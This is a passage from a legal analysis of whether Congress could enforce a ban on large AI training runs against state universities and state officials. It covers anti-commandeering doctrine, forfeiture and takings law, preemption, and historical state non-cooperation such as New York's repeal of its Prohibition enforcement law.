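But a shared cluster serves hundreds of people. If one group broke the ban, every chip its job had used would be connected with the violation, and seizing them all would punish researchers who had done nothing wrong. Federal forfeiture law has a defence for innocent owners, and the university could try to use it if a researcher had disguised the job. However, the statute defines an "owner" as a "person" with an interest in the property, so a university that had argued under *Stevens* that it was not a "person" would have to explain why it was one here.

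The university could also argue that the seizure is an excessive fine. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Court stopped the government from keeping all of the $357,144 that a traveller had failed to report when leaving the country, because the amount was out of proportion to the offence. It is unclear whether the Excessive Fines Clause protects a state. A judge might still prefer a smaller remedy, such as a federal monitor with the power to block large jobs.

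Destroying the forbidden model makes more sense than seizing the cluster, because deleting every copy of the model's weight files would remove the danger without taking the cluster away from other researchers. Sanders and Casar would have their agency supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

### Prison terms and fines

The prison terms need the least adjustment, because they can apply to a university's engineers as well as a company's. California's governor could not pardon those engineers, because governors can pardon only state crimes. But the reported wording covers company decision-makers and "unaffiliated individuals", so it may miss a public university's staff. Congress could fix this by covering anyone who knowingly directs or carries out a forbidden training run.

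The federal government can also seek fines from a state, as it did when it sued California for $100 over the defective coupler. Fines have a weaker effect, because a state pays them from taxes or student fees and its officials lose nothing personally. A fine of $1,000,000 a day, like the one in S. 2938, would come to $365 million in a year, more than New York has committed to Empire AI. That would matter to a state, but most of the people paying would have had no say in the training run.

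### Would the state get compensation?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes "private property" for public use, and this includes property owned by states. The federal government once took a landfill from Duncanville, Texas, for a flood-control project. In *United States v. 50 Acres of Land* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that the city had a right to compensation.

A training ban by itself would probably not require the federal government to compensate the state, because the state would keep its chips and could use them for other work or sell them. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer had built his brewery when beer was legal, and prohibition then destroyed most of its value. The Supreme Court held that Kansas owed him nothing, since it had taken no property and had only forbidden a harmful use. The state's chips would remain more useful than the brewery did,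 since they could still run smaller jobs.

Forfeiture after a violation would not require payment either. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), a wife lost her share of the family car because her husband had used it for sex with a prostitute, and the Court held that the state did not have to compensate her. The university would likewise have no right to compensation if its innocent-owner defence failed. It would also have little claim to compensation for a deleted model. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down cedar trees that carried a disease fatal to apple orchards, and the Court did not require the state to pay for the trees.

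If the new agency instead took over the university's cluster to run its own safety tests, even though the university had not violated the ban, that would be a taking, and California would have a right to payment. When its landfill was taken, Duncanville wanted the cost of a replacement, but the Court allowed only the market value of the old one, which a jury had put at $225,000. AI chips lose value quickly, so the market value of the university's cluster might cover only a fraction of the cost of a new one.

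## Printz v. United States: ordering state officials to enforce the ban

Congress can make a state university stop a forbidden training run, but enforcing the ban also requires finding the runs that private companies hide. Congress could save a great deal of money by ordering state police, utility regulators and permit offices to find them, but the Supreme Court has blocked such orders since 1992, when it decided a dispute over radioactive waste.

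### The waste that New York would not take

Hospitals, laboratories and power plants produce low-level radioactive waste, including medical fluids and used protective gear. After 1979 only three sites, in Nevada, Washington and South Carolina, accepted it from the rest of the country. Their governors grew tired of this, and South Carolina's governor ordered a 50% cut in the amount his state accepted. Congress responded with a law in 1980 and a stronger one in 1985, both based largely on proposals from the National Governors' Association.

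The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. United States* (1992) describes three incentives that the 1985 law used to make each state arrange disposal for its own waste. First, the three host states could charge extra for waste from outside their regions, and the Secretary of Energy paid a quarter of the proceeds to states that met deadlines for developing their own sites. Second, a state that missed its deadlines faced charges of up to four times the normal rate and could then lose the use of the existing sites. The third and harshest incentive, the take-title provision, covered any state that still had nowhere to put its waste in 1996. If the producers asked, the state had to take ownership of the waste and pay for any harm they suffered because it was slow to collect the waste.

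New York picked five possible sites in two counties, where residents objected. The state and both counties then sued. All nine justices upheld the payments and the access rules. A state could turn the money down, and if it lost access, the burden fell on whoever had waste to ship rather than on the state government.

The Court struck down the take-title provision, 6–3. Justice O'Connor reasoned that Congress could not order a state to take over private companies' waste, because that would force the state to subsidise them. Congress could not order the state to regulate waste disposal either, so letting New York pick between the two orders was "no choice at all".

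The three host states replied that New York had asked for the law. One of its energy officials had testified in favour, and Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan had spoken for it on the Senate floor. O'Connor answered that the division of power between federal and state governments protects individuals, so state officials cannot waive it. She added that officials at both levels might welcome such a law, because each could blame the other for an unpopular dump. Under her reasoning, New York could challenge a training ban that ordered its inspectors to enforce it, even if its governor had lobbied for the ban.

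Justice Byron White, dissenting, saw the 1985 law as a bargain among the states. New York had made a promise in return for seven more years of sending its waste elsewhere, and was now breaking that promise. His complaint about New York's conduct is fair, but it would rarely apply to a training ban, which Congress would probably impose without such a bargain.

Congress could adapt the two valid incentives to AI. It could pay states that inspect data centres, or give each state the choice of inspecting them under federal standards or leaving the job to federal agents. It could not make a state choose between inspecting its data centres and paying for the damage caused by any illegal AI system trained in them.

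### What the Brady Act asked of sheriffs

After the decision on radioactive waste, the federal government could still make the narrower argument that Congress may give state officers small, well-defined tasks, even if it cannot order a state to make policy. The Brady Act of 1993 tested that argument.

The Act required the Attorney General to set up a national system for instantly checking gun buyers by November 30, 1998. Until then, Congress gave the work to the chief law enforcement officer of the place where the buyer lived. Before selling a handgun, a dealer had to send that officer the details from a form the buyer had filled in, and usually had to wait five business days. The officer had to make a "reasonable effort" to find out whether the sale would be legal, using state, local and national records. He did not have to stop an illegal sale, or even tell the dealer about it.

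Sheriffs Jay Printz of Ravalli County, Montana, and Richard Mack of Graham County, Arizona, sued and won 5–4 at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Printz v. United States* (1997).

Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, found nothing in the Constitution's text that settled the question, so he turned to what early Congresses had done. In 1789 Congress recommended that state legislatures open their jails to federal prisoners and offered 50 cents a month for each one. When Georgia refused, Congress let the federal marshal rent a temporary jail. Scalia inferred that if Congress had believed it could command state jailers, it would have done so.

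Early Congresses gave duties to state courts, such as recording applications for citizenship. Scalia thought these laws showed nothing about sheriffs, because the Supremacy Clause expressly binds state judges. He found only one early law that gave duties to state executives, the Extradition Act of 1793, which made governors hand over fugitives. That Act carried out a duty the Constitution itself imposes.

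His structural argument started from dual sovereignty, under which each government answers to its own voters. He argued that federal power would grow enormously if Congress could use the police of fifty states "at no cost to itself". The president would also lose control over carrying out federal law, a job the Constitution gives him, because he cannot supervise thousands of local officers. If state police enforced a training ban, for example, the president would have no authority to call off a raid he thought unwise.

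Scalia relied most heavily on precedent, since O'Connor had already written that Congress may not compel states to "enact or administer" a federal programme. The government answered that the sheriffs made no policy. Scalia doubted that, because a sheriff had to decide whether a reasonable effort meant half an hour at a computer or taking detectives off serious crimes, which is a policy decision. He thought the Act would be worse if it left sheriffs no discretion, because it would turn states into what an appeals judge had called "puppets of a ventriloquist Congress".

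Scalia also rejected the idea that Congress had given orders only to individuals and not to the state, because an order to a sheriff in his official role is an order to his office. He noted that the sheriff would take the blame when a faulty record blocked a lawful sale, while members of Congress took credit for gun control without raising taxes to pay for it.

### Why the Court refused to weigh the burden

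The government's last argument was that the checks served an important purpose, took little effort and would soon end. Scalia assumed that all of this was true. He wrote that it might matter for a general law, but held that "no comparative assessment of the various interests" could save a law aimed at directing state officers.

A state that challenged an order to inspect data centres would therefore not have to prove that the work was expensive. An order to carry out one inspection a year would be as invalid as an order to carry out a thousand. Federal lawyers could present strong evidence that large training runs are dangerous, but that evidence would only help them show that Congress may ban the runs.

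The Printz rule is easy to apply, and states can tell in advance which federal orders they may ignore. It also requires courts to strike down even minor, useful duties.

### The dissenters' case

Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for all four dissenters. He argued that the Tenth Amendment was no obstacle, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate the handgun trade, and that nothing in the text lets a local police officer ignore a valid federal statute. Because state officials swear to support the Constitution, he thought it more natural to expect greater federal duties of them than of private citizens.

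Stevens argued that state judges in the 1790s did much of the work that executive officials do today. Under a 1790 law, a crew who thought their ship unsafe could complain to a state court, which sent three experienced people to inspect the ship and report back. Stevens compared this to the work of a regulatory agency. Scalia replied that modern courts also appoint experts, and that the judge under the 1790 law was still deciding a dispute.

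Stevens had a better answer on extradition. In *Puerto Rico v. Branstad* (1987), the Court let Puerto Rico use the 1793 Act to demand that Iowa hand over a fugitive, though the extradition clause mentions only states. The Court relied on the Act alone and saw no problem with ordering a governor to act. That weakens Scalia's claim that duties of this kind come only from the Constitution itself, although the Court in *Branstad* had not been asked to decide the broader question.

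Justice David Souter, who had joined O'Connor's opinion on radioactive waste, found *Printz* closer than he had expected. He based his decision on *The Federalist*, the essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote in support of the Constitution. In No. 27, Hamilton wrote that state legislatures, courts and magistrates would be "rendered auxiliary to the enforcement" of federal laws. Scalia replied that Hamilton's sentence also covers legislatures, and Souter agreed that Congress may not command them. It is hard to see how the same words could allow orders to a sheriff but not to a legislature.

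The most practical objection was that the rule would enlarge the federal government. Stevens warned that if Congress cannot use local officers, it will build "vast national bureaucracies" and leave the states with less to do. Justice Stephen Breyer added that Switzerland, Germany and the European Union have their member states carry out many central laws, partly because they believe this protects local independence. Scalia answered that the Framers knew of similar federations and rejected the model.

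Stevens was probably right that the rule pushes Congress toward a larger federal staff. Sanders and Casar propose a new federal department, which would need its own inspectors. But a training ban needs fewer inspectors than a gun law does. Handguns are on sale all over the country, while a run of 10^25 operations needs a large cluster, usually in one place. A fairly small federal staff could watch the sites capable of such a run. If Congress lowered the threshold until ordinary university clusters counted, or tried to ban small but dangerous biology models, it would need the help of local officers much more.

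Stevens also relied on the argument in *Garcia* that states can protect themselves in Congress. As evidence, he cited a 1995 law that lets a member object to a bill imposing more than $50 million in unfunded duties on states. Congress must then vote openly on whether to proceed, but a majority can still do so, so the law would be a weak protection against a popular ban.

### Would an AI emergency change the result?

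Stevens warned that the country might need local officers before federal staff could arrive, and gave the examples of air-raid wardens, a military draft, the mass vaccination of children in an epidemic and a terrorist threat. An AI emergency could be similar if a dangerous system had copied itself onto computers in hundreds of towns and sheriffs' deputies could reach those computers hours before any federal agent.

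The majority opinions leave little room for an exception. In the radioactive waste case, the government argued that a sufficiently important federal interest could justify orders to states. O'Connor replied that Congress has to regulate directly "no matter how powerful the federal interest". She accepted that the shortage of disposal sites was a pressing national problem, but wrote that the Constitution divides power so that the country can resist concentrating it in response to "the crisis of the day". Scalia quoted that passage in *Printz*.

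The justices also disagreed about what the First World War draft showed. The 1917 draft law allowed the president to "utilize the service" of state officers. Woodrow Wilson asked the governors for help, and they all agreed. Scalia was impressed that a president had been so careful of state independence in wartime. Stevens thought the request showed Wilson's tact and was not evidence about his powers. The episode fits either reading, though it also suggests that states may help in a real emergency without being ordered to.

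The federal government would have two better arguments than urgency alone. Both decisions concerned laws that Congress passed under its commerce power, and Scalia's historical finding was limited to orders that no specific part of the Constitution authorises. The Constitution specifically lets Congress call up the militia to enforce federal law. The National Guard is the modern militia, and its members take orders from the president when called into federal service, so Congress would not need to command the state police.

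Congress could also rely on its war powers. Dissenting in the radioactive waste case, Stevens said there was "no doubt" that Congress could order states to supply troops in wartime, and O'Connor's majority opinion did not dispute this. The Court's decision in *Torres*, which let a former trooper sue Texas under a military employment law, supports the idea that states gave up more of their independence in military matters than in commercial ones.

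If a foreign power attacked the United States with an AI system, a court might well accept a temporary order to state officers under the war powers. It would probably not accept one merely because Congress had declared an emergency in a commercial regulation. The training ban is a poor case for an exception because a large run takes weeks or months, which gives federal agents time to find it and ask a judge to stop it. Stevens's argument is much stronger for containing a system that has already escaped.

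### What Congress may still require

State courts have to hear federal claims. In *Testa v. Katt* (1947), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Rhode Island's courts could not turn away a car buyer who sued under the federal wartime price-control law. Congress could therefore let people who live near a data centre sue the company that owns it for breaking the training ban, and could send those cases to state courts that already hear similar ones. If a company lost, the state's own officers would presumably enforce the judgment as they enforce any other.

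Stevens thought *Testa* undermined the majority's position, since hearing a stream of federal lawsuits is a greater burden than checking a few records. He was surely right about the workloads. Scalia again answered that the Supremacy Clause names judges.

Congress can also give state utility commissions some federal duties. After the energy crisis of the 1970s, it told them to consider certain federal standards, following set procedures, and to decide some disputes under federal law. The Court upheld these requirements in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982). Commissions did not have to adopt the standards, and a state that stopped regulating utilities could ignore them altogether. Stevens objected that no state could realistically stop, because Congress had provided nothing to take the commissions' place. Scalia nevertheless read the case as resting on the states' option to stop regulating and on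 the rule that state bodies deciding disputes must apply federal law, as judges do.

Under *FERC*, Congress could require each utility commission to hold a hearing on whether large electricity customers should disclose what they use their computers for. The commission would have to listen to the evidence, but it could vote against requiring disclosure.

The law on reporting duties is the least settled. In *Printz*, the government pointed to recent laws that required states to take part in federal programmes, and Scalia said that those requiring "only the provision of information" did not raise the precise issue before the Court. O'Connor, who joined his opinion, wrote separately that the Court was right not to decide whether such duties are constitutional. Her example was a federal law that makes police report missing children to the Justice Department. Stevens named others, including reports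 on traffic deaths and leaking underground tanks. In *Brackeen* (2023), the Court allowed Congress to require records from state courts, but the majority's reasoning depended on their being courts.

### Five duties in one bill

Suppose that Congress banned training above 10^25 operations and added these five sentences:

> State police shall inspect any data centre that the Secretary suspects of illegal training.
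>
> Each state utility commission shall investigate whether customers using more than 20 megawatts are training AI systems.
>
> Every electric utility, public or private, shall report customers using more than 20 megawatts to the Secretary.
>
> Every operator of a cluster of 1,000 or more AI chips, including a state university, shall report the cluster's size and largest jobs.
>
> Each state permit office shall send the Secretary a copy of every data centre application.

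**State police inspections** ordered by Congress would be invalid. An officer who searches a company's premises for breaches of federal law is carrying out a federal programme, as the sheriffs in *Printz* were, and an inspection is much more intrusive than a records check. The order would still be invalid if it named county sheriffs or city police, or if Congress promised to pay them. Souter would have required fair payment, but the majority objected to the command itself. Congress could offer contracts to willing police forces or attach conditions to grants.

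**The utility commission's investigation** would also be invalid. Federal lawyers would cite *FERC*, but the commissions in that case had to hold hearings on proposals and decide disputes, while this one would be gathering evidence for federal enforcement. Scalia wrote that the Court would certainly have decided *FERC* differently if the law had given the commissions other kinds of duties.

Congress could redraft the sentence to let each state choose between investigating large customers under federal standards and letting a federal agency take over that part of the regulation and pay for it. The Court approved this kind of arrangement for surface mining in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). The federal agency would have to be a real alternative. If Congress threatened to end all state regulation of electricity without providing a replacement, a court would have good reason to treat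 the choice as an order.

Congress could require a city-owned utility to report its largest power users. Los Angeles owns its electric utility, and a private company supplies many of the towns around it. Both know which customers use the most power because both bill them. The reporting duty would cover both utilities equally, so the Court's reasoning in *Reno v. Condon* would apply, and the city would be reporting as a seller of electricity.

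Requiring a state university to report on its own cluster would be valid for the same reason, since companies and private universities would have to report on theirs too.

**The permit office's files** are the hard case, because the Court has not decided whether Congress may demand them. The demand is small, which favors the federal government. The files already exist, nobody has to investigate anything, and the state remains free to grant or refuse each permit. A court that took the reservations in *Printz* at face value could uphold the demand.

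The state would object that no private party runs a permit office, so the duty cannot apply to everyone. Stevens wrote in dissent that a constitutional problem that disappears when private people share the burden "is not much of a structural problem". Scalia agreed that a shared burden would be lawful but denied that private people could share this one, because the sheriffs had to supply information that belonged to the state and that they could obtain only as officials. Permit files fit that description closely. The state has the slightly better argument, especially since the majority refused to weigh how light a burden is, but a ruling either way would be defensible.

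Congress could avoid the risk by requiring the company that applies for a permit to send the same papers to the federal government. That requirement would regulate only the company.

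## Murphy v. NCAA: ordering states not to permit or fund AI training

Congress cannot make state officials enforce a training ban, but it might try to stop states from undermining one. For example, it might forbid states to license large training runs or to pay companies to build data centres for those runs. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), a dispute over sports betting, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a federal appeals court's earlier view that a law forbidding states to do something is not commandeering because it does not require any official to act.

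### New Jersey's two attempts

By the early 1990s many states had legalised lotteries or casinos, and opponents of gambling feared that sports betting would be next. Congress responded in 1992 with the Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act, which the Justice Department had opposed. The Act made it unlawful for a state to "sponsor, operate, advertise, promote, license, or authorize" betting on sports. It also barred private persons from running such betting, but only where state law allowed it. The Act did not make sports betting a federal crime, but it let the Attorney General and the sports leagues sue to stop violations.

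Four states, including Nevada, could keep the sports betting they already had. New Jersey had a year to legalise it in Atlantic City but did not. By 2011 the city's casinos faced stiff competition, and New Jersey's voters changed the state constitution to allow sports betting. The legislature legalised it at casinos and racetracks in 2012, and the leagues sued.

New Jersey argued that the Act commandeered its legislature. The appeals court disagreed, reasoning that the Act did not require states "to lift a finger". When the state asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, the federal government told the justices that New Jersey was free to repeal its betting bans "in whole or in part". The Court declined to hear it.

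In 2014 the legislature acted on the government's suggestion and repealed its bans, but only for people aged 21 or over who bet at racetracks or Atlantic City casinos. It kept the bans for games involving New Jersey college teams and for college events held in the state. The leagues sued again, and the appeals court again ruled for them because it thought such a selective repeal amounted to an authorisation.

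### Why forbidding a law is also an order

The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2018. Justice Samuel Alito agreed that a state authorises an activity when it repeals a ban on it, even in part. He added that "authorise" makes sense only where the state would otherwise restrict the activity. Nobody would say, for example, that a state authorises its residents to brush their teeth. On that reading, the Act stopped New Jersey from changing its own gambling laws.

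The betting law's defenders argued that Congress commandeers a state only when it tells the state to do something. The radioactive waste law and the Brady Act had done that, while the betting law only told states what not to do. Alito called this distinction "empty". He imagined Congress ordering the states that allowed sports betting to ban it, and ordering the others to keep their bans. He saw no good reason why the first order would intrude more deeply than the second. Under the betting law, he wrote, it was "as if federal officers were installed in state legislative chambers" with the power to stop a vote.

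SCOTUSblog's *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* lists the decision as 6–3, but the commandeering holding had seven votes, because Justice Stephen Breyer dissented only on whether the rest of the Act should survive. Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor assumed for the sake of argument that the majority was right about commandeering and gave no reasons against it. Lower courts therefore have little room to revive the old distinction between ordering states to pass laws and forbidding them from doing so.

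### The test for valid preemption

The defenders also described the Act as ordinary preemption, since federal law often displaces state law. Alito answered that the Supremacy Clause only settles conflicts between federal and state law and gives Congress no power. A preemption provision must therefore rest on another power the Constitution gives Congress, such as the power over commerce. It must also be "best read as one that regulates private actors".

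A provision's wording does not decide whether it meets the second requirement. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 provides that no state shall "enact or enforce any law" relating to an airline's rates, routes or services. Alito read this as giving airlines a federal right to set their own fares and routes, subject only to federal rules, though it is phrased as an order to states. That right overrides any state law that interferes with it.

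The clause that barred states from authorising sports betting neither gave private companies a right to take bets nor forbade them to do so. Only a state could violate it, so the Court treated it as a direct command to states.

### The ban on state-run betting

The 1992 Act also barred states from running sports betting themselves, for instance through a state lottery. The Court struck down that clause too, but on the ground that it was not severable, meaning that it could not stand without the part already held invalid. When part of a law is invalid, a court strikes down the rest if it is evident that Congress would not have passed it without that part.

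Alito thought Congress would not have kept the clause on state-run betting. In 1992 many people saw state lotteries, which sold tickets for a few dollars, as fairly harmless. Casinos had a worse reputation, because gamblers could lose heavily there and organised crime had a history of infiltrating them. Letting states legalise betting in private casinos while banning state lotteries would have seemed "exactly backwards" to that Congress.

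This reasoning concerns what Congress wanted in 1992, so it does not decide whether Congress could forbid states to run a business that everyone else may run. Alito did call such a rule "unusual" and wrote that it was "unclear what might justify such disparate treatment". A state would quote that remark against a law that banned only state-run training. Federal lawyers could quote Ginsburg, who wrote that the clause required states only to "desist from conduct federal law proscribes". The question is still open, because Ginsburg was dissenting and Alito's remark was only part of his attempt to guess what Congress wanted.

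The Court also struck down the clause on private betting. A company violated that clause only if state law permitted its business, so federal law would have banned betting only in the states that wanted it. Alito doubted that Congress had ever intended such a "weird result". Ginsburg objected that the majority should have struck down only the offending provisions, as the Court had done in the radioactive waste and Brady Act cases.

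Congress should therefore be careful about adding orders to states to a training ban, because a court that struck down the orders would have to decide whether the ban could survive. A ban that bound developers whatever their state's law allowed probably would survive, because it could work without the orders. Congress could make this more certain by stating in the law that the ban stands even if the orders fall. A clause that forbade training only "under a state licence" would be at much greater risk, because it would have the same defect as the private betting clause.

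### Licences for training

The core of a training ban meets Alito's test easily:

> No person may train an AI system using 10^25 or more operations.

Congress can use its commerce power to pass a federal ban on AI training, and the ban regulates private developers. In a separate *Murphy* opinion that no other justice joined, Justice Clarence Thomas doubted whether Congress may ban betting that never crosses a state line. He might have the same doubt about a ban on training runs inside one state.

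Suppose that Congress wanted to keep states from working against the ban and wrote:

> No state may license or authorise the training of an AI system using 10^25 or more operations.

This sentence would be invalid on its own. The Court struck down the betting law's restrictions on states both licensing and authorising sports betting. A company that started a large training run would not violate this sentence, just as a bookmaker did not violate those restrictions.

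If Congress enacted both sentences together, a court would probably strike down the second and leave the first in place. Joint enactment would give federal lawyers a better argument, because they could say that the second sentence only states the effect of the first, and that Congress may choose its wording when it preempts state law, as it did for airlines. But the betting law also had a companion clause on private conduct, and the Court still judged the order to states separately. The airline law differs because it protected airlines from state rules, whereas a rule against state licences would not protect developers.

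Congress would lose almost nothing by not forbidding states to license AI training, because a state licence could not excuse a violation of a valid federal ban anyway. To remove any doubt, Congress could specify that a state licence is no defence. That provision would apply to developers, and states could still issue licences that had no effect under federal law.

A rule against authorising AI training could also penalise the most cautious states. Few states restrict AI training, so a state that left it legal would not be authorising it in Alito's sense. New York, however, has halted some state permits for large data centres. If Congress forbade states to authorise such data centres, Governor Hochul might violate federal law by ending the halt she had started, while a state that had never imposed one could carry on as before. New Jersey was in much the same position when it tried to repeal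 its betting bans.

### State money for training centres

Congress might also worry about state money:

> No state may subsidise a centre that trains AI systems.

*Murphy* did not decide whether Congress can bar states from funding AI training. The closest terms in the betting law were "sponsor" and "promote", and the Court struck them down only because it could not separate them from the rest of the law. Federal lawyers could argue that paying a subsidy differs from making law, because a state that gives a company money is acting itself rather than governing others.

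The argument has some force, but a state usually cannot pay a subsidy until its legislature approves the money, and a tax break is a law. New York's legislature, for example, set up the Empire AI programme in a budget bill. A ban on subsidies would therefore control which bills a legislature may pass. Alito objected to the betting law because it "unequivocally dictates what a state legislature may and may not do".

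Congress also could not easily avoid the commandeering doctrine by applying the rule evenly to states and private parties. It could forbid everyone, including states, to finance a training run that the ban already prohibits. For training that remains legal, however, an even rule would have to cut off private investment too. Congress would presumably not want that, because a no-subsidy rule is meant to keep public money out of data centres while letting private money build them. A court would probably strike down the sentence on subsidies, though this is less certain than for the sentence on licences.

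Congress could instead address the companies that take the money:

> No centre that has accepted a state subsidy may train AI systems.

A private company can violate this sentence, but a state legislature cannot. It resembles the betting law's clause on private conduct, since both make the legality of a company's conduct depend on its state's choice. The Court found that clause perverse, but only while working out what Congress would have wanted. Breyer thought the clause valid because it told individuals directly what they could not do, and he noted that no party had argued otherwise.

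The provision would probably be valid against private centres. A state would object that Congress was punishing companies for accepting the state's policy, making the legislature's freedom to offer subsidies worthless. But the Court accepted similar pressure in the radioactive waste case, when it upheld the rule that barred waste from disposal sites if it came from a state that had missed its deadlines. Here the burden would fall on companies, which could refuse the subsidy. A legislature could still offer one, and a governor who lost a data centre could truthfully blame Congress.

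State-run compute is a harder case. If a court treated a state's own spending as a subsidy, this sentence would always close a centre that the state owns and pays for, while an unsubsidised private centre could keep training. The state would argue that this was a ban on state operation under another name, and would quote Alito's remark about disparate treatment. The federal government would answer that the rule closes subsidised private centres too, and could cite Empire AI's consortium, a private corporation that depends heavily on state money. A court could reasonably accept either argument, and Congress could avoid the problem by exempting state-owned centres.

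### The no-subsidy condition in S. 4214

S. 4214, the bill for a moratorium on building AI data centres, shows how easily a rule on subsidies can leave this choice open. In the text the U.S. Senate printed, one condition for ending the moratorium is a law ensuring that "no government subsidy is provided for the construction, upgrading, or operation" of any data centre built or upgraded afterwards.

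The condition describes a law that a future Congress would have to pass and does not itself forbid a state to pay anyone, so a state would have no order to challenge until that law existed. The condition would not bind that Congress, which could repeal the moratorium without restricting subsidies.

The wording does not specify who must refrain. A later law could forbid states to pay subsidies, which would probably be commandeering. It could instead forbid subsidised centres to operate, which would probably be valid for private centres. Either law would fulfil the condition. Congress could also end federal subsidies without Tenth Amendment difficulty, since that is its own money.

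The same problem arises with another condition, that later laws ensure affected communities "are empowered to approve or reject" a data centre. Congress could not order state legislatures to give towns that power, but it could forbid companies from building where a town objected.

S. 4214 has a second provision on subsidies, and this one would take effect at once. The Secretary of Energy would have to publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, each including a certification that the centre "has not utilized any Federal, State, or local subsidies". The bill does not specify who must certify this. If the company that runs the centre must sign, the duty falls on a private party and the state has no complaint. If the Secretary demanded the certificate from a state's economic development office, the office would have to search its own records and perhaps those of towns and counties. That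 would be a heavier duty than handing over permit files, and the Court has not clearly allowed Congress to require even that.

The bill also has no provision for a centre that cannot truthfully make the statement. Many states give data centres tax breaks, and Empire AI has received a large amount of state money. If the Secretary withheld a federal permit because a centre could not make the statement, that would put pressure only on the applicant. Under *Printz*, however, the Secretary could not validly order a state permit office to refuse its own permit.

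### The dispute over federal limits on state AI laws

States have already raised the commandeering objection in a dispute over AI, though there Congress wanted to stop them from restricting the technology. Hung argues that the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws raised a commandeering question, especially in consumer protection, civil rights and elections, where states have long had responsibility. He cites *Murphy* for the principle that Congress may not take over state legislatures to carry out its own policy.

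The objection is weaker under Alito's test than it first appears. The moratorium had the same form as the airline law, and its supporters could say it gave AI companies a federal right to operate free of state AI rules. The airline law was also meant to stop states from regulating where Congress had chosen to deregulate.

Opponents could answer that airlines remained subject to some federal rules, while the moratorium came with none, so it created no right in any ordinary sense and only restricted the states. The distinction is fair, and the Court has not ruled on it. But a company suing to block a state AI law would have been claiming a benefit for itself, which no bookmaker could have done under the betting law. A court might well have upheld most of the moratorium for that reason.

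The objection would have been much stronger against some applications of the moratorium. Read literally, the moratorium covered a state's rules for its own agencies, such as a law requiring human review of decisions made with AI software. No private company has an obvious right to have a state agency use its software without that review, so stopping the state from enforcing the law would look like an order about how to run its own government.

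After the Senate struck the moratorium, President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on December 11, 2025. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, writes that a president generally cannot preempt state law by order, though Congress can preempt some state AI laws. The order instructs only federal officials, so it does not commandeer any state. It creates a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and directs agencies to look for grants they can withhold from states whose laws the administration dislikes. It also tells officials to propose that Congress pass a national law preempting conflicting state laws.

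Bullock expects the lawsuits to have little success without new federal rules to base them on, and thinks the threat to grants could influence states the most. That threat may affect several sources of money, including more than $21 billion from a broadband programme. He cites an argument that smaller conservative states need such funds, while California and New York can afford to do without them.

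A training ban that also forbade state licences would be more vulnerable to the commandeering objection than the 2025 moratorium was, because it would not give any company a right. States would probably use *Murphy* against supporters of a ban who had used it to oppose the moratorium. If Congress later gave some companies federal charters to train, it could also protect them from stricter state laws, and the airline case would then support the federal side.

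### Regulating developers directly

A state could argue more broadly from *Murphy* that a ban on developers has the same effect as an order to states not to permit training. If federal law forbids every large training run, a state law permitting them accomplishes nothing, so the legislature's choice is overridden either way.

Alito wrote for the Court in *Murphy* that Congress can regulate sports gambling directly, and that each state is free to act on its own only if Congress "elects not to do so". The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* also distinguishes regulating private actors directly from commanding state governments. Under a direct federal ban on AI training, a state could still repeal its own restrictions on training or decline to pass any, but its residents would have to obey the federal law.

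The difference between ordering states not to permit AI training and banning it directly is practical as well as formal, because Congress must pay to enforce a direct ban. The Congressional Budget Office expected the betting law to cost the federal government nothing, since state bans already prohibited most of the betting it targeted. Under a direct federal ban, the government would have had to pursue illegal bookmakers in every state. The cost of enforcement would deter Congress less with AI training, because few sites can host a run of 10^25 operations.

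Breyer observed that New Jersey's victory would have been "mostly Pyrrhic" if the clause on private betting had survived, because the state could have legalised sports betting but federal law would still have forbidden its casinos to offer it. A state that licensed large training runs during a direct federal ban would be in the same position.

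## When states refuse to help: Prohibition, immigration and gun laws

A state cannot exempt anyone from a federal training ban by issuing a license, but it can decline to help enforce the ban. Under *Printz*, Congress may not order state officers to look for illegal training runs, and a state legislature may tell those officers not to get involved. States have refused to help enforce federal liquor, immigration and gun laws. Their refusals hurt federal enforcement most when there were many small offenders, or when the state held something that federal agents could not easily get elsewhere.

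### New York repeals its liquor law

The Eighteenth Amendment banned the making and sale of alcoholic drinks from January 1920, and Congress passed the Volstead Act to enforce it. In 1921 New York passed the Mullan-Gage Act, which made violations of the federal rules state crimes, so that state courts could also try bartenders and bootleggers.

New York's legislature repealed the Mullan-Gage Act on May 4, 1923, and Governor Al Smith signed the repeal about four weeks later. He argued that it did not affect Congress's power to enforce the Eighteenth Amendment, according to a contemporary report in *Time*. He was right about the law, since selling liquor in New York was still a federal crime, but the repeal left most enforcement to about 250 federal agents instead of 25,000 state and local officers, according to American Heritage's *1923 Seventy-five Years Ago* (1998).

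The fall from 25,000 officers to 250 overstates the loss, because most of those officers had spent their time on other crimes. New York's police could also arrest people under the federal law if they wanted to. According to another report in *Time*, they had made 2,400 such arrests, about 160 a month, in the 15 months before the state law existed. The report said that New York's officers had a general duty to enforce national laws anyway. Since *Printz*, Congress cannot impose that duty on them.

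The repeal also sent every prosecution to the federal courts, which a newspaper report, *Repeal of Enforcement Law Regarded as Signal Victory for 'Wet' Forces*, predicted would become hopelessly congested. President Warren Harding's administration had expected Smith to veto the repeal. According to the Press Association's *U.S. Affairs*, the administration now planned to send New York the largest staff it could, and its officials expected several months of bootlegging before enough agents arrived.

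The federal government never sent enough agents. In 1929 New York City's police commissioner, Grover Whalen, estimated that the city had 32,000 speakeasies, or illegal bars. If all 250 agents of 1923 had worked there, each would have had 128 speakeasies to watch. Prohibition stayed in force for ten years after New York repealed its own enforcement law, but people in much of the state ignored it.

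### Immigration detainers and information

Some states and cities now have rules, usually called sanctuary laws, that restrict the help their employees may give federal immigration officers. Many of these laws concern detainers, which are requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) that a local jail hold someone for up to 48 hours after they would otherwise be released, so that federal agents can pick them up.

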